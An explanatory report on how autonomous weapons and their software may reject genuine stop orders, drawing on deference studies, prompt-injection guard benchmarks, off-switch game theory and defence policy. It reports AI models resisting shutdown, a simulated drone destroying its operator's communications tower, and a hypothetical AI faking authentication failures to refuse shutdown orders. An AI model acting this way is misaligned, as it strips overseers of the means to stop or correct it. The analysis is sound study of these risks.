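The gap between 58.3% and the cadets' 8.3% comes partly from how the two studies count. Holbrook and colleagues counted only cases where the robot disagreed with the person, while the cadets' figure seems to cover every round with wrong advice. The tasks also differed, since the cadets could check the aircraft against a guide, while the robot's partners had only a memory of something that had lasted less than a second. The partners who gave way to the robot had also been less sure of their first answer. A Patriot operator is probably in a position closer to that of the robot's partners, because the operator sees a symbol on a screen and not the aircraft itself. Still, Holbrook and colleagues say they did not intend their task to model real military procedures.

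People may not notice how much they defer to a machine. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of advice on ethical decisions in the military, many participants wrote that they distrusted a robot's moral judgement, and none mentioned following it blindly. But these were self-reports, and the people who reversed their answers for a robot that gave random advice might have written similar ones.

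Better software could make operators less likely to catch its remaining mistakes. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people failed to catch automation's mistakes significantly more often when it was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied.

None of these experiments tested the failure that mattered most at Gettysburg, where officers had signs of a mistake and gave no order for almost five minutes. Kahn and colleagues could not measure this kind of failure, which psychologists call an error of omission, because participants could correct an answer only after receiving a recommendation. To study such errors, researchers would have to let an attack continue on the screen and record whether anyone stopped it without a prompt.

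### Detectors on drone links

The people in these experiments judged targets rather than orders. Software that screens drone-link traffic for attacks is closer to the problem of a misread recall order, but published false-alarm rates for detectors of malicious commands are hard to find.

The closest figures come from *An agent-based self-protective method to secure communication between UAVs* (2020), which describes a detector for malicious drones in a network. In a test with 120 normal drones and a 5% share of malicious ones, the detector wrongly flagged fewer than 3% of the normal drones and caught more than 95% of the attacks.

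Even at these rates, more than a third of the drones the detector flagged could be friendly, because friends greatly outnumbered enemies, as they did over Iraq in 2003. With a 3% false-alarm rate, the detector would flag between three and four of the 120 normal drones, along with about six malicious ones.

The system then removes flagged drones from the operation. If a flagged drone were relaying a recall, the result would resemble the hostile-sender route, except that the drone would lose its place in the network rather than come under attack.

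The test was not very realistic. The researchers set the number of drones and the share of attackers, and the result of under 3% comes from the lowest share they tried. False alarms increased as they added more drones and attackers. In a war, nobody knows what share of the traffic is hostile, and the enemy can change its methods after seeing what fails.

*Electronic Warfare Cyberattacks, Countermeasures and Modern Defensive Strategies of UAV Avionics* (2025), a survey, gives several reasons why detectors flag harmless events. A sudden change in the wind can make a drone unstable in a way that looks like an attack on its navigation. Overlapping Wi-Fi channels can look like jamming. Detectors also sometimes mistake legitimate messages for attacks because the messages came through an intermediary. A recall order relayed by a friendly aircraft to a drone beyond radio range also comes through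 an intermediary.

Other software checks commands against fixed rules. *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) describes a monitor called DATUM for drones that use MAVLink, a common language for messages between a drone and its ground station. MAVLink has more than 300 commands, from changing the flight path to opening a parachute, and researchers have shown that some harmless-looking ones can crash a drone. DATUM limits what the drone may accept and checks each command as it arrives. Early results suggest that it can prevent such attacks.

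Fixed rules have an advantage for stop orders because engineers can check before a flight whether the monitor would accept each order. But the rules could block a stop order that requires something normally unsafe. For example, a rule against flying into the ground would prevent a munition from obeying an order to crash in an empty field.

### Detectors that guard language models

Language models have a similar problem. A model that reads emails or web pages may find text that someone planted to give it new instructions, an attack known as prompt injection. Developers often put a second model, called a guard, in front of the first to flag suspicious text. If the guard is too strict, it also flags harmless text.

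*InjecGuard* (2024) introduced a test for this error, called NotInject. The researchers compared known attacks with ordinary requests and picked out words that were much more common in the attacks. They removed words that had turned up by accident, then had a language model write harmless sentences containing the remaining trigger words. The test has 113 sentences with one trigger word, 113 with two and 113 with three. Because every sentence is harmless, any that a guard flags is a false alarm.

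Guards have since done fairly well on this test. *Safety Reconstructed* (September 2026) compared several general safety guards, including its own, LLaDA-Guard.

| Guard | False alarms, one trigger word | False alarms, three trigger words |
|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard | 0% | 0% |
| ShieldGemma | 0% | 0% |
| WildGuard | 0.9% | 2.7% |
| Qwen3Guard | 0% | 3.5% |
| Granite | 1.8% | 10.6% |

Granite flagged two of the 113 sentences with one trigger word and 12 of those with three, an increase unlikely to be due to chance. Qwen3Guard's count rose from zero to four and WildGuard's from one to three, numbers too small to show a trend for either guard alone.

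A guard that never flagged anything would also score zero, so this test has to be read together with one that measures how many real attacks the guard catches. *Safety Reconstructed* also reports strong results for LLaDA-Guard on other tests, so the guard's score does not simply come from flagging too little.

A recall would probably be harder for these guards to classify correctly than a NotInject sentence, which contains suspicious words but no attempt to redirect the model. A recall orders the weapon to drop its earlier instructions and do something else, much as a typical planted instruction would. A guard that judges only the text therefore has little basis for telling the two apart. It would do better if it also received the message's authentication result, but its designers would have to supply that result and train the guard to use it.

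Researchers have also reported that some language models resist being shut down, but those findings concern the goals a model pursues, not whether it misidentifies an order or its sender.

### Why a crisis makes errors more likely

A classifier learns from examples, and its measured accuracy applies to similar cases. Where it has seen few or no examples, training has not corrected its mistakes, so its answers may be little better than guesses. It can also learn a pattern that later stops being true. If only enemy aircraft in the training data used a certain type of radio, the software may label a friendly aircraft hostile after an ally buys the same radio. Small Wars Journal's *Algorithmic Fratricide* (2025) argues that an error like the one that destroyed the Tornado in 2003 can now be hidden in training data and in the model's internal numbers.

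People have this difficulty too. In another Canadian experiment that Bryant summarises, participants shot more friends when friends might have a conspicuous feature that normally marked an enemy. The F-15 pilots of 1994 faced a similar problem when they saw Black Hawks with unfamiliar fuel tanks.

A classifier can be wrong with high confidence, whereas a person in an unfamiliar situation may feel unsure. On the NotInject sentences with two trigger words, WildGuard raised one false alarm, with 99.4% confidence. A rule that sends only low-confidence verdicts to an operator would have missed it.

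An overall error rate can hide the problem, because most messages to a weapon are routine. If *s* is the share of genuine messages sent in a crisis, then

overall false rejection rate = (1 − *s*) × routine rate + *s* × crisis rate

Suppose that a detector rejects 1% of routine messages and 40% of crisis messages, and that 2% of the test messages come from crises. The overall rejection rate is then just under 1.8%. A buyer might be satisfied with that, although the weapon would reject two in five of the orders that mattered most. These numbers are invented, but any test made up mainly of routine traffic could mislead in the same way, so the designers need a separate rejection rate for recalls.

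Recalls sent in a crisis also tend to be unusual in several ways at once, and a simple detector can exaggerate how unusual they are. Imagine that one message in ten arrives during jamming, one in ten uses a backup channel, and one in ten comes from an unfamiliar sender. A detector that treats these as unrelated will expect all three together only once in 1,000 messages:

1/10 × 1/10 × 1/10 = 1/1,000

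But jamming and unfamiliar senders are related, because jamming is a good reason to switch to a backup channel, which may run through a station that the weapon has never heard from. If half of the messages sent during jamming arrive this way, the combination will occur once in 20 messages, or 50 times as often as the detector assumes. The detector will then flag a fairly normal event in a jammed area as extraordinary.

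A detector can learn the connection if its training data include enough messages sent under jamming. Peacetime traffic contains few of them, so developers would have to add recalls from exercises and simulations. That should help in the situations those recalls cover, but less in ones nobody rehearsed, such as a recall from a deputy who has just taken over from a destroyed headquarters.

### From the laboratory to a weapon

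Laboratory tests can compare designs and reveal which conditions make errors more common, but they do not give an error rate for a weapon in combat. The size of the test matters as well. If a detector accepts every one of *n* genuine recalls, then by a standard statistical rule

highest plausible false rejection rate = about 3 ÷ *n*

LLaDA-Guard raised no false alarms on 113 sentences, but its true false-alarm rate on sentences of that kind could therefore be as high as about 2.7%. To show that a weapon rejects fewer than one genuine recall in 1,000, testers would need to send about 3,000 recalls without a rejection, under the conditions that matter, including jamming, relays and backup senders.

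Running that many tests with live weapons would cost too much. Engineers could instead feed thousands of recorded or simulated recalls to the weapon's software on a test bench, then check the results with a smaller number of flights. Armed forces and manufacturers may already do this, but none appears to have published how many genuine recalls its weapons rejected.

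## Theory: when a machine should believe an order to stop

Nobody outside the armed forces can calculate how often a particular weapon rejects its own side's genuine stop orders, because the rates are not published. With assumed rates, probability theory can still show what a weapon's software should conclude when an order fails its check. Saying that a machine "believes" an order means only that its software gives the order a high probability of being genuine.

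### How likely a rejected order is to be genuine

Suppose that a stop order arrives and fails authentication. The chance that it was genuine anyway depends on three quantities:

- *g* = the share of arriving stop orders that are genuine
- *a* = the chance that a genuine order passes the check
- *f* = the chance that a forged order passes the check

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, divides the genuine orders that fail by all the orders that fail:

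chance that a rejected order is genuine = *g*(1 − *a*) ÷ [*g*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *g*)(1 − *f*)]

As an illustration, take a check that passes 98% of genuine orders and 0.1% of forgeries. If 99% of arriving orders are genuine, then 10,000 orders include 9,900 genuine ones, of which the check rejects 198. They also include 100 forgeries, and the check rejects practically all of them. About two-thirds of the rejected orders are therefore real. The result changes greatly as forgeries become more common:

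| Share of arriving orders that are genuine | Chance that a rejected order is genuine | Chance that an accepted order is genuine |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 66% | over 99.9% |
| 90% | 15% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 0.2% | 99.1% |

The failed check is equally strong evidence in all three rows, because a forgery is about 50 times as likely to fail as a genuine order (0.999 ÷ 0.02). The rows differ only in the share of arriving orders that are forged. With these error rates, most rejected orders are genuine if that share is less than about 2%. That could easily be true in an exercise, or against an enemy who jams signals but does not forge orders.

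Even if nine out of ten orders are forgeries, an order that passes this check is almost certainly real. The theory therefore gives little support to software that treats an authenticated recall as suspect because it looks odd, unless there is reason to think the enemy has stolen a key.

An operator whose recall fails will probably send it again. If every failure had a separate cause, a second one would be strong evidence of a forger. With *g* at 99%, the chance that the sender was genuine would fall from 66% to about 4%. But an operator using last week's key will fail every time. If all genuine failures are of this kind, the second failure adds almost no evidence and the chance stays near 66%. Software that treated the attempts as independent would wrongly raise its estimate that this operator was an enemy after each failed attempt.

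The share of orders that are genuine, *g*, is the hardest quantity to estimate because it depends on what the enemy chooses to send. Recalls are also rare, so a few weeks of war would provide very little data. Testers can measure *a* on a bench, and cryptographers can put a limit on *f*, but designers have to assume a value for *g*. The table shows how much the result depends on that value.

### Comparing the harm of the two errors

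Whether the weapon should obey a rejected order also depends on the harm each mistake would do. Let *p* be the chance that the order is genuine. Obeying does less harm on average if

harm of ignoring a real order ÷ harm of obeying a false one > (1 − *p*) ÷ *p*

If there is a 15% chance that the order is real, obeying is right when ignoring a real order does more than about 5.5 times the harm of obeying a false one. That threshold falls to about 0.5 times at 66% and rises to about 450 times at 0.2%.

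If the invented drone flying to a captured radar site ignores a genuine recall, it kills friendly troops. Obeying a forged recall leaves an enemy radar working until someone sends another drone. Most commanders would judge the first harm to be far more than 5.5 times as bad as the second. On that judgment, the drone should turn back even if its software estimates an 85% chance that the recall is forged.

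### How an enemy would respond

This reasoning treats the share of forgeries as fixed, but an enemy can change it. If a weapon obeys stop orders that fail authentication, an enemy can stop an attack without a key. An enemy who knows the rule will send more forgeries, and the rule will become less useful as *g* falls.

Suppose that ignoring a genuine order does 20 times as much harm as obeying a forged one. With the same illustrative check, obeying orders that fail it does less harm than ignoring them as long as more than about 71% of arriving orders are genuine. But while the weapon obeys such orders, the enemy can call off the weapon's attacks by forging them. Once forgeries exceed about 29% of arriving orders, the weapon does less harm by ignoring every order that fails, including genuine ones, so the rule no longer helps an operator whose key has expired.

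Game theory suggests a middle position, in which the weapon unpredictably obeys only some failed orders, so that forging them is barely worth the effort. But if forging takes the enemy almost no effort or risk, the weapon has to ignore almost all failed orders to deter it. The argument for obeying doubtful orders is therefore strongest where forging is difficult or risky, for instance when the enemy has trouble reaching the weapon's receiver or would reveal a transmitter's position by trying. It is weak against a well-equipped enemy close to the target.

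### The off-switch game

Even a machine that is sure who sent an order needs a reason to obey it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) shows how a machine's uncertainty about its own goal can give it one.

In the game, a robot can take an action at once, switch itself off, or wait and let a human decide. Acting at once stands for any way of bypassing the human, including disabling the off switch. The human knows how much the action is worth, and switching off is worth zero. The robot does not know the action's worth, but its designers built it to maximise whatever the human values.

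The radar site makes a convenient example, with invented values. Hitting the site is worth +10 if the enemy still holds it and −30 if friendly troops do. The drone's software puts the chance that the enemy holds it at 80%. The average values are:

- attack without listening: 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2
- give up the attack: 0
- let a fully informed commander decide: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8

Deferring gains 6 over the next best choice, because the commander will stop the attack only when it would do harm. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to a perfectly rational human is never worse than the alternatives, and is always better if the action might be either good or bad. This holds even if the robot's software rates the action as very likely to be good.

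People are not perfectly rational and radio links are not perfectly reliable, so suppose the drone receives the right decision with probability *r* and the opposite decision otherwise. Deferring is then worth 14*r* − 6.

| Chance that the right decision arrives | Value of deferring | Gain over attacking without listening |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 8 | 6 |
| 90% | 6.6 | 4.6 |
| 70% | 3.8 | 1.8 |
| 57% | about 2 | about 0 |
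| 50% | 1 | −1 |

At 50% the off switch might as well be a coin toss. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this case to lightning, which may well switch a robot off but contains no information about whether the robot was doing harm. Their general formula, for a robot whose uncertainty follows a bell curve, separates the two effects:

gain from deferring = *σ*² × *k* − |*μ*| × *c*

Here *μ* is the action's expected value, *σ*² measures the robot's uncertainty about that value, *c* is the chance that the human overrules the robot's best guess, and *k* measures how strongly the human's decision depends on the action's true value. The second term is what the robot would lose if the corrections came at random. Jamming lowers *k* because the signal the drone receives depends less on the commander's decision.

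An enemy who controls the channel can do more harm than lightning, by stopping good attacks and letting bad ones continue. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) models an unreliable human as someone who pursues the right goal with some probability and its exact opposite the rest of the time. The paper uses the opposite goal to represent human mistakes and does not discuss enemies, but that goal describes an enemy forger fairly well. In the formula, *k* can then become negative, and when it does, deferring is never the best choice.

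A recall channel also has two separate error rates, which the table above combines into one. A needed stop order may fail to take effect, and a false one may stop a good attack. If *s* is the chance that a needed order works and *j* the chance that a false order stops a good attack, the drone's gain from listening is

0.2 × 30 × *s* − 0.8 × 10 × *j* = 6*s* − 8*j*

Without forgeries, even a poor channel helps. If only one needed recall in ten gets through, the gain is still 0.6. If nine in ten get through, the drone would do better without a receiver only if the enemy's forged recalls stopped more than about two-thirds of good attacks. These results depend on the invented values, but they show why a moderate risk of forgery need not make a recall channel useless.

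### Overconfidence and private information

The case for deferring is much weaker if the weapon's software is overconfident. Suppose the classifier in the example puts the chance that the enemy holds the site at 99.9% instead of 80%. The calculated gain from listening falls to 0.03*s* − 9.99*j*. Even if nine in ten needed recalls get through, one false stop in about 370 good attacks would cancel the benefit. If false stops were more common than that, the software would calculate that it should ignore the channel, and if the 99.9% estimate was wrong, it would be ignoring the one source that could correct it.

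Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that a robot with no uncertainty about a human's preferences should defer only to a human who never makes a mistake. Their example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which should not give the toddler an off switch. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) confirms this in a model where the robot estimates the human's preferences from a signal. If the human is fallible, the robot will leave its off switch enabled only if it is uncertain about those preferences.

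More uncertainty is not always better. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that an underconfident robot will be ineffective, and a weapon that had to ask about every target would be little use where radio contact is poor. A weapon's uncertainty should match its real error rate, which is hard to achieve in the unfamiliar situations where recalls are most likely.

*The Veto Variable* (2026) cites work by Carey showing that, even within this framework, a machine can resist correction if it misjudges the human's rationality or values. Overestimating how many stop orders the enemy forges would have much the same effect on a weapon.

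The original game also assumes that the robot can get further information only from the human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources might do better to disable its off switch, gather the information itself and then decide. A drone with a good camera is in that position, or its software may calculate that it is. But the camera may show only trucks and a radar dish, when what matters is who captured them an hour ago, and perhaps only headquarters knows that.

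*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) studies cases like this, where each side knows something the other doesn't. In its example, an assistant has code for deleting files that works on only one version of the user's operating system. Only the user knows which version the computer runs, and only the assistant knows which version the code fits. Code for the old system is worth 3 on the old system and −1 on the new one, where it fails harmlessly. Code for the new system is worth 5 on the new system and −5 on the old one, which it crashes.

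If the assistant always asks, the pair can average at most 1. If it runs the old code without asking and asks only about the new code, the average rises to 1.75. The best plan therefore sometimes has the assistant act without asking the user, even though the user is perfectly rational and shares its goal.

Garber and colleagues also prove that the machine can always defer if the human knows everything it knows. When the human knows only some of it, giving them more information can sometimes make the best plan less deferential, and so can letting the human and machine exchange a limited message. A better display at headquarters would therefore not necessarily make such a weapon more obedient.

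These results assume ideal players who get one turn each, and Garber and colleagues also assume that asking the human has no downside. No weapon in service is known to use such a calculation to decide whether to obey its operator. The games are more useful for showing that deference depends on the machine's uncertainty, the operator's knowledge and the reliability of communication between them. None of the games includes an impostor, so a designer who applied their results to a recall channel would have to add the chance of forgery separately.

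### Whether stopping is always the safer mistake

Many people would have a weapon stop whenever it receives anything resembling a stop order, because a strike called off by a false order can usually happen later, while an attack on friendly troops cannot be undone. For a drone attacking a fixed site, this is a good argument, except that the enemy could exploit the rule.

It fails for a weapon that protects people. *Rise of the Machines or Just a Routine Test?* (Wood, 2023) points out that many navies already use autonomous anti-missile systems such as Phalanx, a gun that serves as a ship's last defense. Suppose such a system is about to fire at an approaching object when a stop order arrives and fails its authenticity check. The object is a friendly jet with two people aboard if the order is genuine, and a cruise missile that will kill 20 sailors if the order is forged.

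Ignoring a real order does a tenth as much harm, measured in lives, as obeying a false one. The system should then obey only if the order is more than about 91% likely to be genuine. In the most favourable row of the earlier table, two-thirds of rejected orders are real, so even there the system would do less harm by firing.

The numbers are invented, and it is a strong assumption that every forged order coincides with a real missile. If only half the forged orders did, the threshold would drop to about 83%. But an enemy has most reason to forge a stop order when a missile is on its way, so the two would probably coincide. A drone can circle while its operator checks whether an order is real, but an interceptor has only seconds.

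The Gettysburg case shows why this argument does not justify ignoring stop orders in general. The cruiser's crew were also defending ships against cruise missiles, but the objects they fired at were friendly jets. The comparison of harms depends on how likely the object is to be a missile, and the weapon's software may misjudge that likelihood.

Work on shutting down AI systems has run into similar exceptions. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) limits the usual requirement, that a machine shut down when asked, to specified circumstances, because the desirable response may vary with the situation. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) cites three requirements from Carey and Everitt. A machine should shut down on request, keep a human informed enough to know when to make the request, and do no harm by shutting down. A missile already in the air may be unable to meet the third requirement,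 because it must still come down and could cause harm where it lands.

Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, describe an AI system that disobeys a command because it recognises that obeying would create a hazard. They list this as one way of losing control, even though the system is acting in line with its designers' aims. That seems right, because a machine that is mistaken about the hazard would also refuse, and the operator may have no way to tell the difference until afterwards.

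Some military writers see such refusals more favourably. Wood describes a benchmark that Andrew Hill and Gregg Thompson of the US Army War College proposed for autonomous weapons. It tests for justified disobedience, in which the machine departs from its orders to achieve a greater aim. Armies value this in officers, but an officer can explain the decision to a court martial. A weapon that passed this benchmark would have shown that it can set aside genuine orders.

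### The bombers in *Fail-Safe*

In the novel *Fail-Safe* (1962), by Eugene Burdick and Harvey Wheeler, American bomber crews mistake a real recall order for a trick. A technical fault sends an attack order to a group of nuclear bombers, and Soviet jamming prevents the crews from checking it. Their orders are to ignore any spoken message once they have passed a certain point, because the enemy could imitate a voice. The president radios them to turn back, but they fly on. In the 1964 film, the lead pilot's wife also pleads with him in vain. One bomber destroys Moscow, and the president has New York bombed to avert a wider war.

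The crews' training amounts to setting *g* for spoken recalls close to zero. In the story, every one of those recalls is genuine and the attack order is false. The crews check recalls strictly but accept the attack order, which no commander gave, because it comes through equipment they trust.

Comparing the harms would favour obeying the president. Even if only 0.2% of such calls were genuine, obeying would be the better choice if ignoring a real one did more than 450 times the harm of obeying a false one, and destroying two cities could well be more than 450 times as harmful as abandoning one raid. The rule's defenders would answer that if a convincing voice could turn bombers back, the Soviet Union could cancel every raid, and the bombers would no longer deter anyone. On this view, obeying a false recall would destroy the whole deterrent, so the ratio between the two harms would be much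 smaller.

Both arguments have some force, and the novel can't be used to decide between them because its events are invented. It is useful as a thought experiment because nobody in it is irrational or disloyal. The crews do what their training requires, and the rule fails in a situation its designers thought they could rule out.

A real crew nearly made a similar error five days after the book's publication. Leys's *Autonomous Weapon Systems, International Crises, and Anticipatory Self-Defense* recounts how American warships dropped practice depth charges on 27 October 1962 to make the Soviet submarine B-59 surface. The submarine had been out of contact with its command for two days, and its crew believed they were under attack. They had nuclear torpedoes and permission to use them without asking Moscow. Vasili Arkhipov, the second-in-command, did not think the Americans were attacking,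 and he prevented a launch by refusing his consent. The signal came from an adversary and was not a stop order from the crew's own side, but the incident shows that a crew cut off from headquarters can mistake a message for an attack, and that one person who reads it differently can be enough to prevent disaster.

### Disobedience that resembles a misreading

The bomber crews would have turned back if they had known that the voice was the president's. We can separate misreading from disobedience in a weapon the same way, by asking whether it would stop if its software had verified that the order was genuine. If it would, the fault is in how it identifies orders, and otherwise the fault is in its goals. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes a control loop that has broken down from a subsystem whose goals do not match those of the people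 in charge.

Colijn and Podar's imagined unit, which continues after a recall because it must "defend at all costs", fails this test. In terms of the off-switch game, its designers have made it certain of its goal, so its software does not treat the recall as a reason to stop.

A fixed goal can also lead to misreading if software uses it to estimate who sent a message. For example, the unit's software might assume that its commanders would order a withdrawal in one mission in 10,000, while the enemy would forge such an order in one mission in 100. An order that passes the illustrative check is still about 91% likely to be genuine, so good authentication overcomes a fairly extreme assumption. But if the software puts the chance of a real withdrawal order at one in a million, an order that passes is only about 9% likely to be genuine. The software would then reject a properly authenticated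 recall as an enemy deception, because its designers had built in the assumption that the real commanders would almost never send one.

The 2023 story of a simulated drone that attacked its operator, which was only a thought experiment, is also an example of disobedience. In the version that spread online, according to Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* (2023), trainers taught the drone not to attack its operator, and it then destroyed the communications tower that carried the operator's orders.

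Destroying the tower literally disables the off switch, which the off-switch game predicts for a machine that is certain of its goal and has a fallible human in charge. This partly supports Colonel Hamilton's view that the outcome was plausible, but only for a drone able to work out that the tower mattered. Wood, who treats the story as a problem of matching a machine's goals to its users', argues that testing exists to catch such behaviour, and that a drone that showed it would fail the Pentagon's review.

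Barrett and colleagues describe another scenario, which they credit to Anthony Aguirre's *Control Inversion* (2025), where misreading an order is hardest to distinguish from disobeying it. An AI system normally has to authenticate its controller before acting on a command. A system pursuing its own goals might manipulate the authentication mechanism and claim that the controller is an imposter. It would then have an apparently legitimate reason to refuse every order, including an order to shut down.

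From outside, this would look exactly like a failed check. The log would contain a received message and a rejection, so the operators would look for an expired key or a damaged signal. They might send a new key, and the system could reject that too. The system is disobedient under the test above, because it would not stop even if it were certain who gave the order, but the only visible evidence would point to a misreading.

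The scenario requires a machine with goals that conflict with its orders, some model of how its controllers check on it, and the ability to alter its own authentication. A munition that compares a short code with a stored key has none of these. Barrett and colleagues include the scenario in what they call a preliminary list of possible failures, and it is hypothetical rather than an experimental result. It becomes more relevant if designers let one large program handle both the mission and the checking of orders, because the same software whose goals could conflict with a recall would also determine whether the recall is real.

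## What official rules require about stopping a weapon

Public rules on autonomous weapons deal mainly with whether a person can stop one. The United States also requires protection against outsiders who interfere with its weapons. But neither the US rules nor the main international texts require anyone to measure how often a weapon rejects a genuine stop order.

### The Pentagon's directive

The most detailed rules are in the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Testing and training must give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will complete its engagements within a time and area that fit the intentions of its commander and operator. If the weapon cannot do so, it must end the engagement or get more input from the operator before continuing. Scharre (2023) notes that the 2023 version added the limit on area to the 2012 version's limit on time,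 and softened "ensure" to "provide sufficient confidence".

A smaller change of wording in 2023 made the rule stricter. The 2012 version required a weapon that could not keep to its limits to terminate the engagement or "seek" more input, so it could arguably have requested input, received none and continued. The weapon must now "obtain" that input, so if it has lost its link, it has to terminate the engagement.

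This rule would not have helped in the invented case of the drone and the captured radar site. The drone was still within its time and area limits when headquarters sent the recall, so it could have ignored the order without breaking either limit.

The directive's requirements for a stop function are less definite. Operators must have clear procedures to "activate and deactivate system functions". An operator-supervised weapon must, by definition, let them terminate an engagement before it does unacceptable damage, but the directive does not require every autonomous weapon to be operator-supervised. A munition with no radio, like the cancelled LOCAAS, could apparently comply if its time and area limits were tight enough. US senator Gallego (2026) says the directive's procedures ensure that weapons allow for termination, which is fair for supervised weapons but overstates the rules for the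 rest.

The directive also incorporates the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, one of which calls for the ability to disengage or deactivate systems that "demonstrate unintended behavior". This covers a weapon that malfunctions but fits a recall less well, because the drone flying to the radar site was doing what its operators had intended until the news changed. The words "abort" and "recall" do not appear in the directive.

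Much more of the directive deals with protection against interference, and it refers to interference by unauthorised parties eight times. Designers must include anti-tamper mechanisms and cybersecurity in proportion to the harm that an unintended engagement or an intruder could cause, and any AI must be resilient against spoofing. The Department of Defense's 2012 version addressed "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties". The newer wording is broader, since an enemy who jams a recall order interferes with a weapon without taking control of it.

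The directive requires testers to try the weapon in realistic conditions against "adaptive adversaries" who use countermeasures. After later changes to the weapon, they must check that critical safety features still work. The main measure of success is the number and severity of unintended engagements, defined as the use of force against people or objects that commanders did not intend to target. An attack that went ahead because the weapon rejected a recall order would probably count as an unintended engagement, so a careful tester could include recall orders in the trials.

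However, nothing requires the tester to do so, or to report refused recalls separately. "Sufficient confidence" also has no numerical threshold. If testers sent 30 genuine recalls and the weapon accepted them all, the true refusal rate could still be as high as about 10% by the usual statistical rule (3 ÷ 30).

As a result, contractors have more reason to stop a weapon from obeying forged orders than from refusing genuine ones. A weapon that obeys a forged order has clearly failed to keep out unauthorised parties, but one that refuses a genuine order is counted as a failure only if someone thought to test for it. Contractors can reduce the first risk by making the check on orders stricter, which usually makes the weapon refuse genuine orders more often.

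The Pentagon could correct this without rewriting the directive. One of its under secretaries already oversees the setting of minimum reliability thresholds for autonomous functions and testable requirements for a weapon's non-AI parts, which normally include command authentication. A maximum rate of refused recalls would fit in either the thresholds or the requirements.

### Exemptions and a pending update

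Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed ships against sudden or massed attacks are exempt if they are meant to engage objects and not people. Patriot and Aegis, the systems in the 2003 and 2024 shootdowns, broadly fit that description when used against missiles. Exempt weapons must still go through testing, but they do not need three senior officials to confirm that operators know how to deactivate them.

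The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need". Human Rights Watch criticised the 2023 version for still allowing waivers and for leaving key terms ambiguous.

The Pentagon did not revise the directive in 2025. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-11, that ordered an update, as reported in DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). The deadline was early September, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. The 2023 text is still the only public version.

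Senator Gallego's office (2026) published questions for the defense secretary, including how the new directive would prevent friendly fire by autonomous weapons and whether adversaries might deliberately cause such incidents. Gallego worried that a rapid update might speed up fielding and compress testing. Congress has also been considering its own rules, and the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the House committee's version gives the Pentagon more discretion than the Senate's.

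### The Political Declaration and the UN draft

The United States launched the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* in 2023, and dozens of other states have endorsed it, but it is not legally binding. It calls for safeguards against failures, such as the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that shows unintended behaviour. The wording closely follows the Pentagon's ethical principle, so it has the same weakness when a weapon is working properly but its commanders have changed their minds. The declaration also calls for rigorous testing of safety and security, but does not mention forged or refused orders.

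The most direct language on stopping a weapon comes from the GGE on LAWS, a UN expert group that meets under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty restricting particular kinds of arms. Under one measure in the group's *Rolling text*, dated 18 December 2025, states should ensure that people can deactivate autonomous weapons "in a timely manner", "and/or" that the weapons have a mechanism to destroy, deactivate or neutralise themselves.

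Because of the "and/or", a drone with no radio would comply if it destroyed itself after a set time. That could prevent it from wandering for hours, but the timer would run out at the same moment no matter what its operators learned after launch. In the invented case, a drone 20 minutes from the radar site with 30 minutes left on its timer would still have attacked the troops there.

Another measure is meant to prevent a weapon from significantly changing its own mission without human intervention. Genuine and forged recalls both satisfy this measure because a person sends them. The draft calls for a "responsible chain of command and control" but doesn't require the weapon to check that an order came from that chain. It also calls for testing, including realistic simulations, without specifying which errors to count.

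States would have to investigate incidents that may have violated the laws of war. If a weapon rejected a recall order and killed people on its own side, the incident might not qualify, because killing one's own forces by mistake is not usually a violation.

The draft changed considerably in 2026. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists new versions from 7 July and 3 September. On 1 September, Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026) urged states to keep paragraph 36, which then included the ability to "deactivate or neutralize" a weapon.

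The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September. At a meeting the following week, Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs were missing, according to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Neither Austria nor the group's chair mentioned deactivation, so their statements don't show whether that measure stayed in the report.

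Even if it did, states would still disagree about its force. Just before the adoption, Türkiye said in a United Nations meeting that it understood the references to control and human judgment as creating no new legal standard and requiring no constant, direct control.

### The Red Cross position

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, wants a binding treaty. In 2021 it recommended requirements that would let people supervise autonomous weapons, intervene, and deactivate them in time. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC urges states to keep all four measures in paragraph 36 of the July draft, but does not mention deactivation.

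The ICRC also wants weapons to be tested in "realistic and variable operational environments" and to identify, select and engage targets reliably. These demands concern targets more than orders, and a weapon that recognises every tank correctly could still fail to respond to recall orders.

The ICRC's proposed limits on targets would not solve the problem either. The ICRC would ban autonomous weapons that target people and restrict the rest to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. These limits would protect civilians, but they would allow the hypothetical drone to attack a captured radar, because it is still a military radar.

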